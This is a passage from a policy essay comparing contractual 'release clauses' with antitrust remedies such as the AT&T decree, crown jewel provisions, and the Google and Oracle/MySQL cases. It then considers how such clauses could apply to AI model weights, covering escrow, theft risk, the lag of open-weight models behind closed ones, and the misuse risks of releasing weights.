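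A drafter could combine a release clause with a fixed date, so that every version is released to the public after four years, or sooner if the owner misbehaves. Users would then get each version eventually, even if the custodian never acted.

### Choosing between them

| | Open licence from the start | Fixed-date licence | Release clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate | Usually two to five years after each version | Nothing before the trigger, then often a notice period |
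| Cost to the owner | Loses exclusivity at once, but can still sell exceptions to copyleft | Loses exclusivity over old versions | Little if it keeps its promise, potentially a lot if it does not |
| Future versions | Not covered if one company controls the rights | Covered only while the owner keeps using the licence | Covered if the contract says so and the custodian can get the code |
| Need for a custodian | None | None | Usually essential |
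| Resistance to capture | Strong if ownership is scattered under copyleft, or if users can pay for a fork | Weak when technology ages quickly | Strong only if the owner expects the custodian to act |

People who want a technology to be open from the start do not want to rely on its owner behaving well. Yevgeniy Brikman, one of OpenTofu's founders, told the Linux Foundation (2023) that the essential building blocks of the internet "must be truly open source", because otherwise the industry has no "solid and predictable underpinnings". He wanted a foundation to hold the project for the same reason. Edge warns that a company's promise never to change its licence again is not an "ironclad guarantee", because a new owner could abandon that promise.

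KDE's supporters had the same worry about a single owner but answered it differently. Schumacher describes the Qt foundation as a response to concerns that licences alone "were not enough to keep free software free". On this view, users need some control over what the owner does next, as well as rights to what it has already published. A release clause also leaves the owner with something to sell. That would matter to a company like Redis, which complained that cloud providers "reap the profits" from open software without contributing in proportion.

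Brikman's answer is safer if the owner will give up control and several companies will pay for the work. Trolltech was not offering to give up control of Qt in 1998, and KDE's volunteers could not have paid eighteen engineers for five years. For users in that position, a release clause is worth having even if the program is already open source, because they may not be able to afford a fork when the owner closes the next version.

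## How release clauses compare with antitrust remedies

KDE's volunteers got a release clause because Trolltech was willing to sign one. An owner that sees no benefit in such a promise can refuse. Antitrust law can force an owner to open its technology even if it never promised to.

An antitrust authority first has to prove that the owner broke the law, or persuade the owner to settle. Dominance alone is legal. In the United States, the government must show that a company has monopoly power and gained or kept it by shutting out rivals, not just by having a better product. The European Union similarly prohibits abusing a dominant position.

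If the authority wins, the usual remedies require the owner to license its patents or other rights to others (a *compulsory licence*), share data, make its product work with rival products, or sell part of the business (*divestiture*).

In 1998 the computer maker Sun Microsystems complained to the European Commission that Microsoft was withholding information that other companies' servers needed to work with Windows. The Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose the information in 2004, and later fined it €899 million for charging unreasonable prices for access until October 2007. In December 2007 the developers of Samba, an open-source program for sharing files with Windows computers, got the documentation for a one-off payment of €10,000. This came nine years after Sun's complaint, but it gave them practical know-how that a bare licence often leaves out.

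### The AT&T decree of 1956

In January 1949 the US government sued AT&T, which controlled most of the country's telephone service. AT&T also owned a manufacturer, Western Electric, and the two companies jointly owned Bell Labs, where researchers had recently invented the transistor. The government alleged that AT&T's telephone companies bought nearly all their equipment from Western Electric, which left other manufacturers with few customers. It wanted AT&T to sell Western Electric.

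AT&T kept it. The Defense Department, which relied on the company for military work, lobbied on its behalf, and the case ended on 24 January 1956 in a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. The decree had these main terms:

- AT&T had to license every patent it already held, free of charge, to anyone who applied. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already exchanged patents with AT&T, did not get the free terms.
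- It had to license its later patents for a reasonable royalty.
- It had to supply licensees with technical information about its equipment for a reasonable fee.
- It could ask an applicant for a licence to the applicant's own patents in return, also for a reasonable royalty.
- It had to stay out of almost every business except regulated communications and government work.

The free licences covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of all the US patents then in force. Many had nothing to do with telephones.

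*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) counted how often later patents from other companies cited each Bell patent, as a sign that someone had built on it. It compared each Bell patent with patents from other owners that were of the same age and technology class and had the same number of citations before the lawsuit. If the two groups had similar histories and only the Bell patents gained citations after 1956, the decree was probably the reason.

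In the 2017 working paper, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that the decree increased this follow-on innovation by 17%, meaning that the Bell patents drew about 17% more citations than the comparison patents. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase. A large company could often have negotiated a licence anyway by offering its own patents in exchange.

The increase came entirely from outside telecommunications. The study found no lasting effect within that industry, which had prompted the lawsuit, probably because manufacturers that could use the patents for free still had almost nobody to sell telephone equipment to. AT&T's telephone companies kept buying from Western Electric. The government sued again in 1974, and AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984.

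Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation. The decree also kept AT&T out of other industries as well as freeing its patents, which may have encouraged inventors there by assuring them that AT&T would not compete with them. Still, the comparison is careful, and the contrast between industries is hard to explain except by AT&T's hold on its customers.

A release clause has the same limitation. If Qt's owner also controlled the only shop from which people could install programs built with Qt, a BSD release would help developers very little. Drafters should therefore check whether users would still need the owner's permission for anything else after a release.

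### Crown jewel provisions

The antitrust remedy most similar to a release clause is the "crown jewel" provision in a merger settlement. Merging companies often agree to sell part of their business to preserve competition. Because the buyer will compete with them, they have a reason to delay the sale and let that part of the business decline. Under a crown jewel provision, a company that misses the sale deadline must give up something more valuable or easier to sell.

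For example, a merged food company might have six months to sell a brand worth 100. If it fails, an independent trustee can sell a factory worth 250 instead, at whatever price it can get. As with Qt's twelve-month rule, the trigger is a missed deadline, which is easy to check, and the parties have agreed on the consequence in advance. However, the company loses less than the factory's full value because it receives the proceeds. If the factory sells for 180, the company loses 70, whereas an owner gets nothing for a technology released to the public.

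Authorities disagree about whether these provisions are wise. The European Commission accepts them in its 2008 guidance on merger remedies when it doubts that the first sale will go through, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used them in its settlements. The US Justice Department strongly disfavoured them in its 2004 guide. It reasoned that if the first package was enough to protect competition, the larger one was excessive, and if it was not enough, the department should have demanded more at the start. Bidders could also exploit the provision. In the example, a company willing to pay 90 for the brand might stall, hoping to buy the factory cheaply a few months later. The European Commission reduces that risk by keeping the deadline out of the published decision.

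There is little direct evidence on how well the threat works. The large official studies of merger remedies measure whether the sales restored competition, which depends on much besides the crown jewel. If a provision did work, the only visible result would be a sale on time. Authorities increasingly avoid relying on the threat by requiring the companies to find a buyer before the merger can go ahead. The drafter of a release clause could similarly ask the owner to deposit the code and train a second maintainer before users commit.

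When a merger settlement requires a licence instead of a sale, authorities have to watch the owner for much longer. In 1995 the medical device maker Boston Scientific promised to license its ultrasound catheter technology to Hewlett-Packard and supply it with catheters. Boston Scientific then withheld a new model. In 2003 a court ordered it to pay about $7 million, but by then Hewlett-Packard had left the market.

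### The Google cases

The US government recently asked for something like a crown jewel provision in two cases against Google. It lost both requests.

| | Search | Advertising technology |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 20 October 2020 | 24 January 2023 |
| Finding that Google broke the law | 5 August 2024 | 17 April 2025 |
| Ruling on remedies | 2 September 2025 | 2 September 2026 |
| Time from complaint to that ruling | 4 years 10 months | 3 years 7 months |
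| Final judgment | 5 December 2025 | Draft filed on 2 October 2026 |
| Appeals | Both sides have appealed | The Justice Department was considering its options in September |

In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. His remedies, set out in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), require Google to give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some of its data about users, and to supply them with search results and text advertisements. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, or to order it to sell the Android operating system if the other remedies failed.

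The judgment lasts six years and took effect 180 days after the court entered it, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six-year search remedies*. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government cross-appealed in February. Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) calls the limits the government is appealing modest. The appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on 21 October.

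Google also asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. He refused in May, five and a half years after the complaint. Hoodline's *D.C. Judge Keeps Heat on Google Over Search Data Sharing* (2026) reported that he refused partly because he expected any sharing to take a while anyway.

The advertising case concerned DFP, the Google ad server that website publishers use to manage their advertising space, and AdX, the Google exchange that auctions that space. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied the two together. The government wanted Google to sell AdX and to publish DFP's "final auction logic", the code that picks the winning advertisement, under an open-source licence.

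This would have been a court-ordered release. According to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026), Google would have had twelve months to hand the code to a neutral administrator. If competition had not returned after three years, Google would have had to sell the rest of DFP too. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) explains that half of Google's revenue from AdX and DFP would have gone into escrow to pay for the administrator and publishers' switching costs. The plan would therefore have given the administrator a source of money, which KDE's foundation has only through Qt's owner.

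The government wanted the code open-sourced so that outsiders could confirm that Google was not rigging its auctions. Google replied in its closing brief that publishing data about the auctions would let publishers see how they worked without the "damage and unworkability" of open-sourcing the code. But PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026) reports that Google had itself modelled open-sourcing it. Some of Google's critics also had doubts about the plan. AdExchanger's *How Google Stands in the DOJ's Ad Tech Antitrust Suit* reports that Arielle Garcia of the advertising watchdog Check My Ads said the government had made its own task harder by introducing the idea of a final auction logic.

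Brinkema rejected all three proposals. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her conclusion that divestiture was "neither realistic nor needed". According to Montoya, Brinkema thought a break-up would be too complex, noted that the government had not secured a buyer, and expected that AI might unsettle the market anyway. The lack of a buyer was an objection only to the sales, since open-sourcing the code did not require one.

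Instead, Google must make its tools work with those of its rivals. It has to build a connection that lets Prebid, an open-source tool that publishers use to run their own auctions, get bids from AdX. The Department of Justice (2026) called the result a significant victory, which is partly spin, since the department had argued that only structural changes would work. But connecting AdX to Prebid may help publishers more than seeing Google's auction code would have, because they can switch to Prebid and still reach Google's advertisers. The code alone would not have given them that access.

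The government and Google could not agree on the final wording. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 41-page draft with each side's preferred text in square brackets. The government wants the exchange open within six months, and Google wants twelve, or up to twenty-four for publishers outside the United States. Brinkema had not signed the draft when Rijo wrote on 6 October.

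According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, the Justice Department and the FTC have lost all three of their attempts to break up major technology companies, including the FTC's case against Meta. An owner that expects this record to continue has little reason to fear losing its technology through an antitrust case, though it may have to share some of it.

### Oracle, MySQL and the right to fork

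Antitrust authorities sometimes consider an open-source licence when they decide whether to intervene. In April 2009 Oracle, the largest seller of databases, agreed to buy Sun Microsystems, which owned the open-source database MySQL. The European Commission worried that Oracle would neglect MySQL to protect its own expensive product, and opened an in-depth investigation that September.

MySQL was available under the GPL, so anyone could fork it. Its original author, Michael Widenius, had already started a fork, MariaDB, but he argued that this was not enough. MySQL's owner had made its money by selling exemptions from the GPL, and a fork's developers could not sell them because they did not own the copyright. Widenius and his allies suggested several remedies, including that Oracle sell MySQL, or that it release past versions, and new ones for about three years, under a permissive licence.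 The permissive licence would have had much the same effect as a BSD release of Qt.

In December 2009 Oracle published ten pledges instead. It promised to keep releasing new versions of MySQL under the GPL and to spend at least as much on its development as Sun had. The pledges lasted five years at most, and Oracle did not name a custodian or accept any penalty for breaking them.

The Commission cleared Oracle's purchase without formal conditions on 21 January 2010. It found that many users saw another open-source database, PostgreSQL, as a credible alternative, and that forks of MySQL might also grow into serious competitors. It also took Oracle's pledges into account. The right to fork therefore helped Oracle by making the purchase look less harmful to competition.

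The Commission was broadly right about the forks. MariaDB later replaced MySQL as the standard database in several versions of Linux, and Oracle kept publishing MySQL under the GPL after its pledges expired. But in 2011 Oracle began adding features that only paying customers could use. Oracle's GPL pledge did little to prevent this, because Oracle could still sell a version with more features alongside the free one.

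The Commission could have asked for a clause releasing MySQL under a permissive licence if a paid version stayed ahead of the free one for a year. This would have given users firmer protection than a pledge. Oracle might have accepted, since it needed the Commission's approval and Sun was losing customers with every month of delay. A merger review may be an authority's best opportunity to get such a clause, because the owner wants approval quickly.

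US and German authorities protected existing licences in 2011, when a group that included Microsoft, Apple and Oracle was buying 882 patents from the software company Novell. Open-source developers feared lawsuits. The Justice Department let the purchase go ahead after the buyers agreed to take the patents subject to the GPL and to the licence of the Open Invention Network, whose members promise not to use their patents against Linux.

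### Reach, proof and supervision

| | Release clause | Antitrust remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The custodian, and users if the contract lets them sue | Competition authorities, and in some countries private companies that the conduct has harmed |
| What they must prove | That the trigger has occurred | Market power and illegal conduct, unless the owner settles |
| Speed | Fifteen months at the earliest for Qt | Usually years, though a merger review takes months |
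| Unwilling owners | Cannot bind an owner that never signed | Can bind any company within the authority's jurisdiction |
| Supervision | Little after a full release | Often years of monitoring |

The biggest advantage of antitrust law is that it applies even to companies that never agreed to a release clause. The companies that users most need protection from are often powerful enough to refuse one. Google, for example, had no reason to promise publishers in advance that it would open its auctions. Users can get a release clause from such a company only before it becomes dominant, when few of them know they will need one.

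A release clause is much easier to enforce than an antitrust remedy if its trigger is clear. KDE's foundation can establish that Qt's owner is late by checking its release dates. The government had to define a market before it could establish that Google had monopolised it, and Google could dispute each step. The custodian also doesn't have to justify the size of the remedy to the same extent. An antitrust remedy has to fit the violation, and the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, argues in its *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) that Mehta's data-sharing order doesn't. A custodian can face a similar objection under the rule against penalties, but the owner has at least agreed to the terms.

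Google told Brinkema that the government's only real reason for wanting a divestiture was that it did not trust the company to obey orders, and that the law does not allow divestiture for that reason. According to Montoya, she agreed that courts do not impose such remedies just to give people certainty. In a contract, however, users can demand a release clause because they do not trust the owner, and nobody has to prove that the distrust is justified.

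Appeals can also delay the strongest antitrust remedies. During closing arguments, Brinkema said that orders about Google's conduct could take effect during an appeal, whereas a divestiture would probably be harder to enforce. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google’s ad tech empire* puts an appeal at 18 to 30 months. The case had already taken three years and seven months, so a sale might not have started until more than five years after the complaint. With a present grant, by contrast, the custodian can publish unless the owner persuades a court to stop it.

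Once a technology is public, nobody has to supervise the owner's use of its former monopoly, whereas an order to share data or cooperate with rivals needs constant supervision. The government warned Judge Brinkema that such orders would turn the court and the plaintiffs into "ad tech bureaucrats". In the search case, according to the Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026), the two sides were already arguing in May about how much Google could see of the information that other companies gave to the technical committee overseeing Google. But an authority that keeps supervising can also respond to new kinds of misconduct, while a custodian that has released the code has nothing left to threaten the owner with.

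Release clauses and antitrust remedies can support each other. If an authority's final decision against the owner triggers a release, the owner has more to lose by breaking competition law. Users could also complain to an authority about an owner that bought its way out of a clause, although the authority would still need evidence of harm to competition.

### Can competitors agree on a joint clause?

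An owner may refuse a release clause because its competitors have not signed one. If they all signed together, none would be at a disadvantage with investors. But antitrust authorities are most suspicious of agreements between competitors. A clause between one owner and its users, like Qt's, carries much less antitrust risk.

The most dangerous joint clause would be one in which competitors agree that any company charging more than a certain amount loses its exclusivity. Users might welcome such a clause, but in Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society (1982), the US Supreme Court held that an agreement among doctors on maximum fees was illegal price-fixing, even though the limits were supposed to protect patients. One owner can safely promise its customers a price limit, but competitors should not set one together.

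A joint clause could also reduce the incentive to innovate. In 1955 American car makers agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without royalties. The Justice Department sued in 1969, alleging that they had used the arrangement to avoid competing on cleaner cars and to delay installing the equipment. The companies settled without admitting the allegations and gave up the agreement. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel.

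A release clause should do less damage than the car makers' agreements, because each company keeps its inventions unless it misbehaves. The danger depends on what counts as misbehaving. Companies could probably defend a clause triggered by suing users over old patents. A clause that punished any company for improving its product faster than the others would look a lot like the European cartel, whatever reason the companies gave.

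Who receives the technology also matters. In Associated Press v. United States (1945), newspapers that shared a news service had made it hard for their own competitors to join, and the Supreme Court held that this broke antitrust law. If the signatories of a joint clause released a technology only to each other, a company left outside could make a similar complaint. LOT Network reduces this risk by keeping its membership open, and a release to the public avoids it.

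Competitors should not act as custodian, because their meetings would give them an excuse to exchange plans and prices. It would be safer for each company to sign a separate contract with an independent custodian, which would keep each company's confidential information separate and decide each case on its own. Some risk would remain, because a court can infer an agreement between the companies if each signed only on condition that the others did.

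American companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Avanci, which licenses many companies' mobile phone patents to car makers as a package, got a favourable letter in 2020 after about eight months. Such a letter does not bind private plaintiffs or foreign authorities, so companies that sell worldwide would need advice in each major market before they signed.

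## Whether a release clause could work for advanced AI models

A brief search found no AI developer that has bound itself to publish a model's weights if the developer misbehaves. A confidential contract could contain such a clause, but the public could hardly rely on it without knowing it existed.

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed White House commitments that include independent audits, but these are weaker than a release clause. The title of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* indicates that the companies risk only their reputations if they break them.

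### The nearest proposals

Vendrov and Kozak's *A Viral License for AI Safety* proposes a licence modelled on the GPL. Researchers would publish code and trained models under it, and others could build on them only if they followed safety rules and passed the same rules on. The suggested rules include outside audits, a fixed list of safety practices, a duty to share extreme profits, and a promise like OpenAI's to help a careful rival that is close to building AGI. A committee of respected researchers could decide whether someone had broken the licence.

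Most breaches would go to court. For a drastic breach, Vendrov and Kozak suggest stopping publication of all work that builds on the licensed material, possibly by everyone who had accepted the licence. This is the reverse of a release, because everybody would lose access to other people's future work along with the offender. The offender would also keep whatever it had already downloaded. A company with a large private research staff would suffer less than a university.

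One reader objected that large companies carefully avoid GPL code and write their own replacements. Vendrov replied that the GPL can destroy a company's ability to sell proprietary software, whereas most of the safety rules would add only a small overhead. He made an exception for a rule binding companies to future versions of the licence, because it might give an outsider too much control over them. He is probably right about the overhead, but a company that can write its own code can avoid even a small burden. The licence would also have little legal force over models if copyright does not protect weights.

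In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) asks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. The duty would not depend on misconduct, so even a well-behaved developer would lose its exclusivity, and the threat of release could no longer be used to deter misconduct. Gold would exempt models that a company uses only internally. A developer could therefore keep exclusive control of its best model by not offering it to the public, which may be worse for the public than selling access at a high price.

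### What a custodian could release

| Item | Could a custodian release it? | What recipients could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, if it has a copy | Run the present model and adapt it |
| Code for training and running the model | Yes, though some of it may work only on the developer's own systems | Run the model efficiently and train others |
| Training data | Partly, because other people own some of it and some is personal | Check how the developer made the model, or remake it |
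| Research methods | Only what the staff have written down | Build the next model |
| Computing power | No | |
| Staff | No | |

Even developers that choose to open their models seldom publish everything in the first four rows. When the Chinese company Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it published the weights, a technical report and some of the software it uses to run AI agents at scale, The Decoder reported. It withheld the training data, describing only how it had collected them. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that outsiders therefore can't reproduce the model from scratch.

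Users who only want to keep a service running need little more than the weights and the code that runs them. Rivals who want to keep up with the developer also need its methods for building models, because without them they couldn't make a better one. A developer will probably be most reluctant to release its methods, since they would help competitors with every future model.

A contract cannot transfer a developer's staff, but the developer can promise to let them work for whoever takes over the model and to waive the confidentiality terms that would keep them from explaining how it works.

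### Keeping a copy outside the company

A developer in breach has a strong incentive to stall when the custodian asks for the weights, so the custodian needs a copy in advance, as in software escrow. The copy must be current, complete and safe from theft, all of which are harder to ensure for model weights than for ordinary software.

Models go out of date quickly. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July and a much stronger successor, K3.1 Pro, in October, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. An annual deposit would have missed one of them. The contract should require a deposit on the day the developer starts using a model, even if only internally. Otherwise the developer could delay the commercial launch and leave the custodian with the previous version.

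To check that a deposit is complete, the custodian would have to run the model and compare its answers with those of the developer's paid service. For a large model, this takes a cluster of specialised machines. If the custodian rents them, the weights will be on another company's computers during the test.

The deposited copy of an internal model can't be compared with a paid service, so somebody would have to check it inside the company. Gold notes that Anthropic committed in September to embedding outside evaluators in the company. Such evaluators could confirm to the custodian that the deposited model is the one staff use, if their terms allowed it.

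Theft is the hardest problem. Kimi K3's parameters, about 2.8 trillion of them, would take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, which fits on a portable drive. Someone who stole a closed model of that size would have everything a release would have given the public, and could keep the model secret or sell it to a government.

The custodian can encrypt the copy and split the key among several people. If any three of five key holders can open the file together, a thief has to corrupt three of them, and three refusals would block a release. Requiring four holders makes theft harder, but then two refusals would block a release. The developer should not hold a share or choose the people who do.

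Encryption doesn't protect the model while the custodian is testing it, so the custodian would have to run the tests in a guarded building with security-trained staff. A small volunteer foundation like KDE's could not do this. The custodian would need a large budget, and the developer should pay for several years in advance so that it can't cut off funding during a dispute.

### A lead of about three months

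How much a developer would lose from a release depends largely on how far its model is ahead of those anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high as a given open model on an index of many tests.

On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears. The other major open releases that Raschka lists came between 71 and 175 days after a closed model had reached the same score.

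A release on Qt's timetable would therefore be almost useless as a threat. If open models take three months to catch up, after fifteen months the public would receive a model that free alternatives had matched a year earlier. Customers who had built software around that model could still move to a cheaper host without changing anything, and competitors could study its design. But these losses would be small for a company whose newest model is several generations ahead.

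As with any fast-moving technology, the clause has to cover each new version to be a serious threat, so the custodian needs frequent deposits.

The three-month figure could also change for reasons unrelated to the developer. According to *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), some US officials were reportedly considering in July a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure. A ban would therefore have nearly doubled an American developer's lead over the free models its domestic customers could use, and also the time in which a release could hurt the developer.

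Open models are further behind in some skills than in others. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that they trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If a model was unusually good at hacking, the custodian would therefore have longer to release it while doing so would still hurt the owner, but people would also least want the custodian to publish such a model.

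### Models that the public has never used

Raschka compares only publicly available models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its cyber capabilities (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). In April 2026 the company reported that a preview version had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser.

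It is hard to say how long a private lead of this kind lasts. Fortune (2026) described Kimi K3, launched that July, as a Mythos-level model that had arrived months ahead of schedule. But The Decoder reported that K3's cyber capabilities were far behind those of the leading models in a British test. So the lead may have been short in general ability but much longer in hacking.

A clause that left out unreleased models would miss the strongest ones and encourage developers to keep them private. Including unreleased models would give the custodian much more valuable collateral. But the custodian could then be holding a file that the developer had judged too dangerous to sell, so a threat to publish it might not be believable.

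### The dispute over harm

People who favour wide access to AI often see it as protection against concentrated power. Howard (2023) argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that anyone with the full version of a powerful model has far more power than someone who can use it only through a restricted service. The developer's staff can study and alter the model, and use it to build better ones faster. Howard thinks that if only a few companies have this access, even the governments that regulate them will be at a disadvantage. On this view, a release would punish the developer and also help to correct a dangerous imbalance of power.

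Gomes (2026) adds in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models may move the danger elsewhere. People who can't get a model through a supervised channel may use an unsupervised one, and countries without their own models become more dependent on foreign suppliers. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools, but employees breaking office rules are weak evidence of how criminals would behave. The point about dependence is stronger, because most countries cannot train a leading model themselves.

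The main argument against a release clause is that nobody can take back a released model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do while it hosts a model: watch for misuse, cut off a user, improve the safeguards, or withdraw the model. It can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. Users can also remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 of computing, so a safety test of the original model is weak evidence of how altered versions will behave.

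Gomes answers that closed models have the same weakness if the developer lets customers retrain them. In one experiment, researchers undermined the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining the model on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. But Toh and Jain point out that the provider of a closed model can detect such an attack and cut off the attacker, which is probably the more important difference.

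Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more is still uncertain. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender must guard against all of them, and that experts in early polling leaned towards attackers benefiting more, at least in the short term. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir's Karp* that Amodei also disputes the claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He still calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

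Thinking Machines, a developer that publishes open models, takes a middle position in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It would first offer a model through a monitored service, then add hosted retraining and access for vetted defenders, and publish the weights only when the evidence supported doing so. A model that is too dangerous to publish today may become safe enough once others have repaired the weaknesses it could exploit.

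A release clause fits badly with this approach, because the release date would depend on when the developer broke its promise rather than on whether hospitals and banks had repaired their software.

Another difficulty is that removing dangerous material from a model's training data can reduce a dangerous ability without eliminating it. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before releasing the model openly. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version still solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for the earlier K3.

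Moonshot also had to do this during training. A custodian that receives finished weights can't change what the model was trained on. The contract could require the developer to deposit a second version trained without the dangerous material, but this would add to the cost. Judging by Moonshot's figures, the second version might also be nearly as good at hacking.

The danger of a release also depends on what people can already download. Moonshot reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro probably added little for anyone who wanted to attack software. A custodian could therefore publish only models that free ones had nearly matched, but such a release would do the developer little harm. Publication hurts the developer most when its model is far ahead of the free ones, and the risk to the public is also likely to be highest then.

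### Weights without computing power

Some people doubt that publishing weights would redistribute much power. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would need more than forty times the memory of a 32-gigabyte laptop. Training a successor takes far more equipment than running the model.

Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China has about 15%. These clusters are groups of specialised chips that train and run large models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those countries have regions that offer GPUs. Most people would therefore have to pay a company with a large data centre to use a newly released model. The release would end one developer's exclusivity but strengthen a few cloud companies, some of which develop leading models themselves.

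Release would still give customers some protection, because those who can choose among five hosts are harder to exploit than those who have only one, even if all five are large. Running costs also fall quickly. Gomes cites a finding that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Smaller organisations could eventually afford to run the released model, though by then it would no longer be among the best.

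A release clause could require the developer to contribute computing power as well as weights. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes public computing pools such as the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC. A developer in breach might have to pay for a year of capacity in such a pool, reserved for universities and small companies that want to use the released model. The custodian should collect the money in advance, for the same reason that it collects the weights in advance.

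### A graded clause

A clause with several steps could punish a developer without immediately publishing a dangerous model. Garrido-Merchán draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities that had long managed shared fisheries and forests tended to use graduated sanctions. Their monitors were also accountable to the people who used the resource, or were users themselves. An auditor the developer chose and paid would not meet that standard.

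Suppose an invented developer promises to sell access to its models to every lawful customer on published terms. It then cuts off three companies whose legal software competes with its own. The contract might work like this:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | An independent auditor reports the breach to the developer and the custodian |
| 14 | A neutral panel confirms it, and a thirty-day cure period begins |
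| 44 | If the developer has not cured the breach, three vetted cloud companies may host its newest model, and a public testing body receives access |
| 134 | If the breach continues, the custodian may publish the weights, provided the testing body finds that this would add little danger |

To cure the breach, the developer must restore the three customers' access and pay them what it earned by excluding them. If it refuses, the customers can get the same model from one of the new hosts on day 44, so this step repairs the harm as well as punishing the developer.

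The hosts would keep the safeguards that publication destroys. Toh and Jain propose a similar arrangement for the most capable models in general, in which vetted organisations would get access under contracts that require identification and logging and let the provider revoke access. If the developer reformed on day 60, the hosts could stop the service and delete their copies. The custodian would have to check that they had done both, and each extra copy would be another target for thieves.

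The timing suits a lead of about three months. If the model was new on day 0, slightly more than half of a 93-day lead would remain on day 44, so losing exclusivity would still be expensive for the developer. By day 134, free models would probably have caught up with that version. Publishing it then would be fairly safe but a weak punishment, unless the clause also covered the developer's later models.

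Public bodies already do some of the necessary testing. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British and American institutes jointly evaluated a model whose developer was about to publish its weights. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that Amodei wants safety tests to be mandatory before any model, open or closed, is released. If that became law, a model would presumably have to pass the tests before a custodian could release it too.

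If the testing body can veto publication, a developer could protect itself from publication by leaving dangerous abilities in its model. To discourage this, the contract could admit more hosts every ninety days for as long as publication remained unsafe. The developer would then lose its exclusivity to a growing number of competitors even if the public never received the file.

A developer worried about misuse might accept such a clause even if it would refuse one that led straight to publication. It would still have to trust the hosts. They are its competitors and would gain from a finding against it, so they should have no part in choosing the auditor or the panel.

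### A company that wants power

The hypothetical developer above wanted to sell more legal software. A more ambitious company might train a model that is much better at AI research than anything on the market, keep it secret, and use it to build the next model.

Depositing the secret model, as the clause requires, would give the custodian something valuable to release, so the company would probably not do it. Staff or embedded evaluators might report the omission, and the contract could treat a missed deposit as a breach with a very short cure period. But the custodian would still have only the previous model to release. Letting rivals host that model would cost the company some sales, which it might accept in exchange for a large private lead. The company would also keep its data centres and researchers.

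The custodian has to act early, while the company still needs customers and investors and the last deposit is still close to its best model. It would help if the company's cloud supplier had also agreed to suspend service after a missed deposit. Although a release clause can't give the public computing power, a supplier can withhold it from the company. This would work only if the supplier were willing to turn away one of its largest customers and the company didn't own its data centres.

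Even a complete and current deposit would not deter a company that expected to become too powerful for a court to control. A clause is more likely to work against ordinary commercial abuse, where the company weighs the profits from the abuse against those it would lose if the technology were released.

### A government that takes over the company

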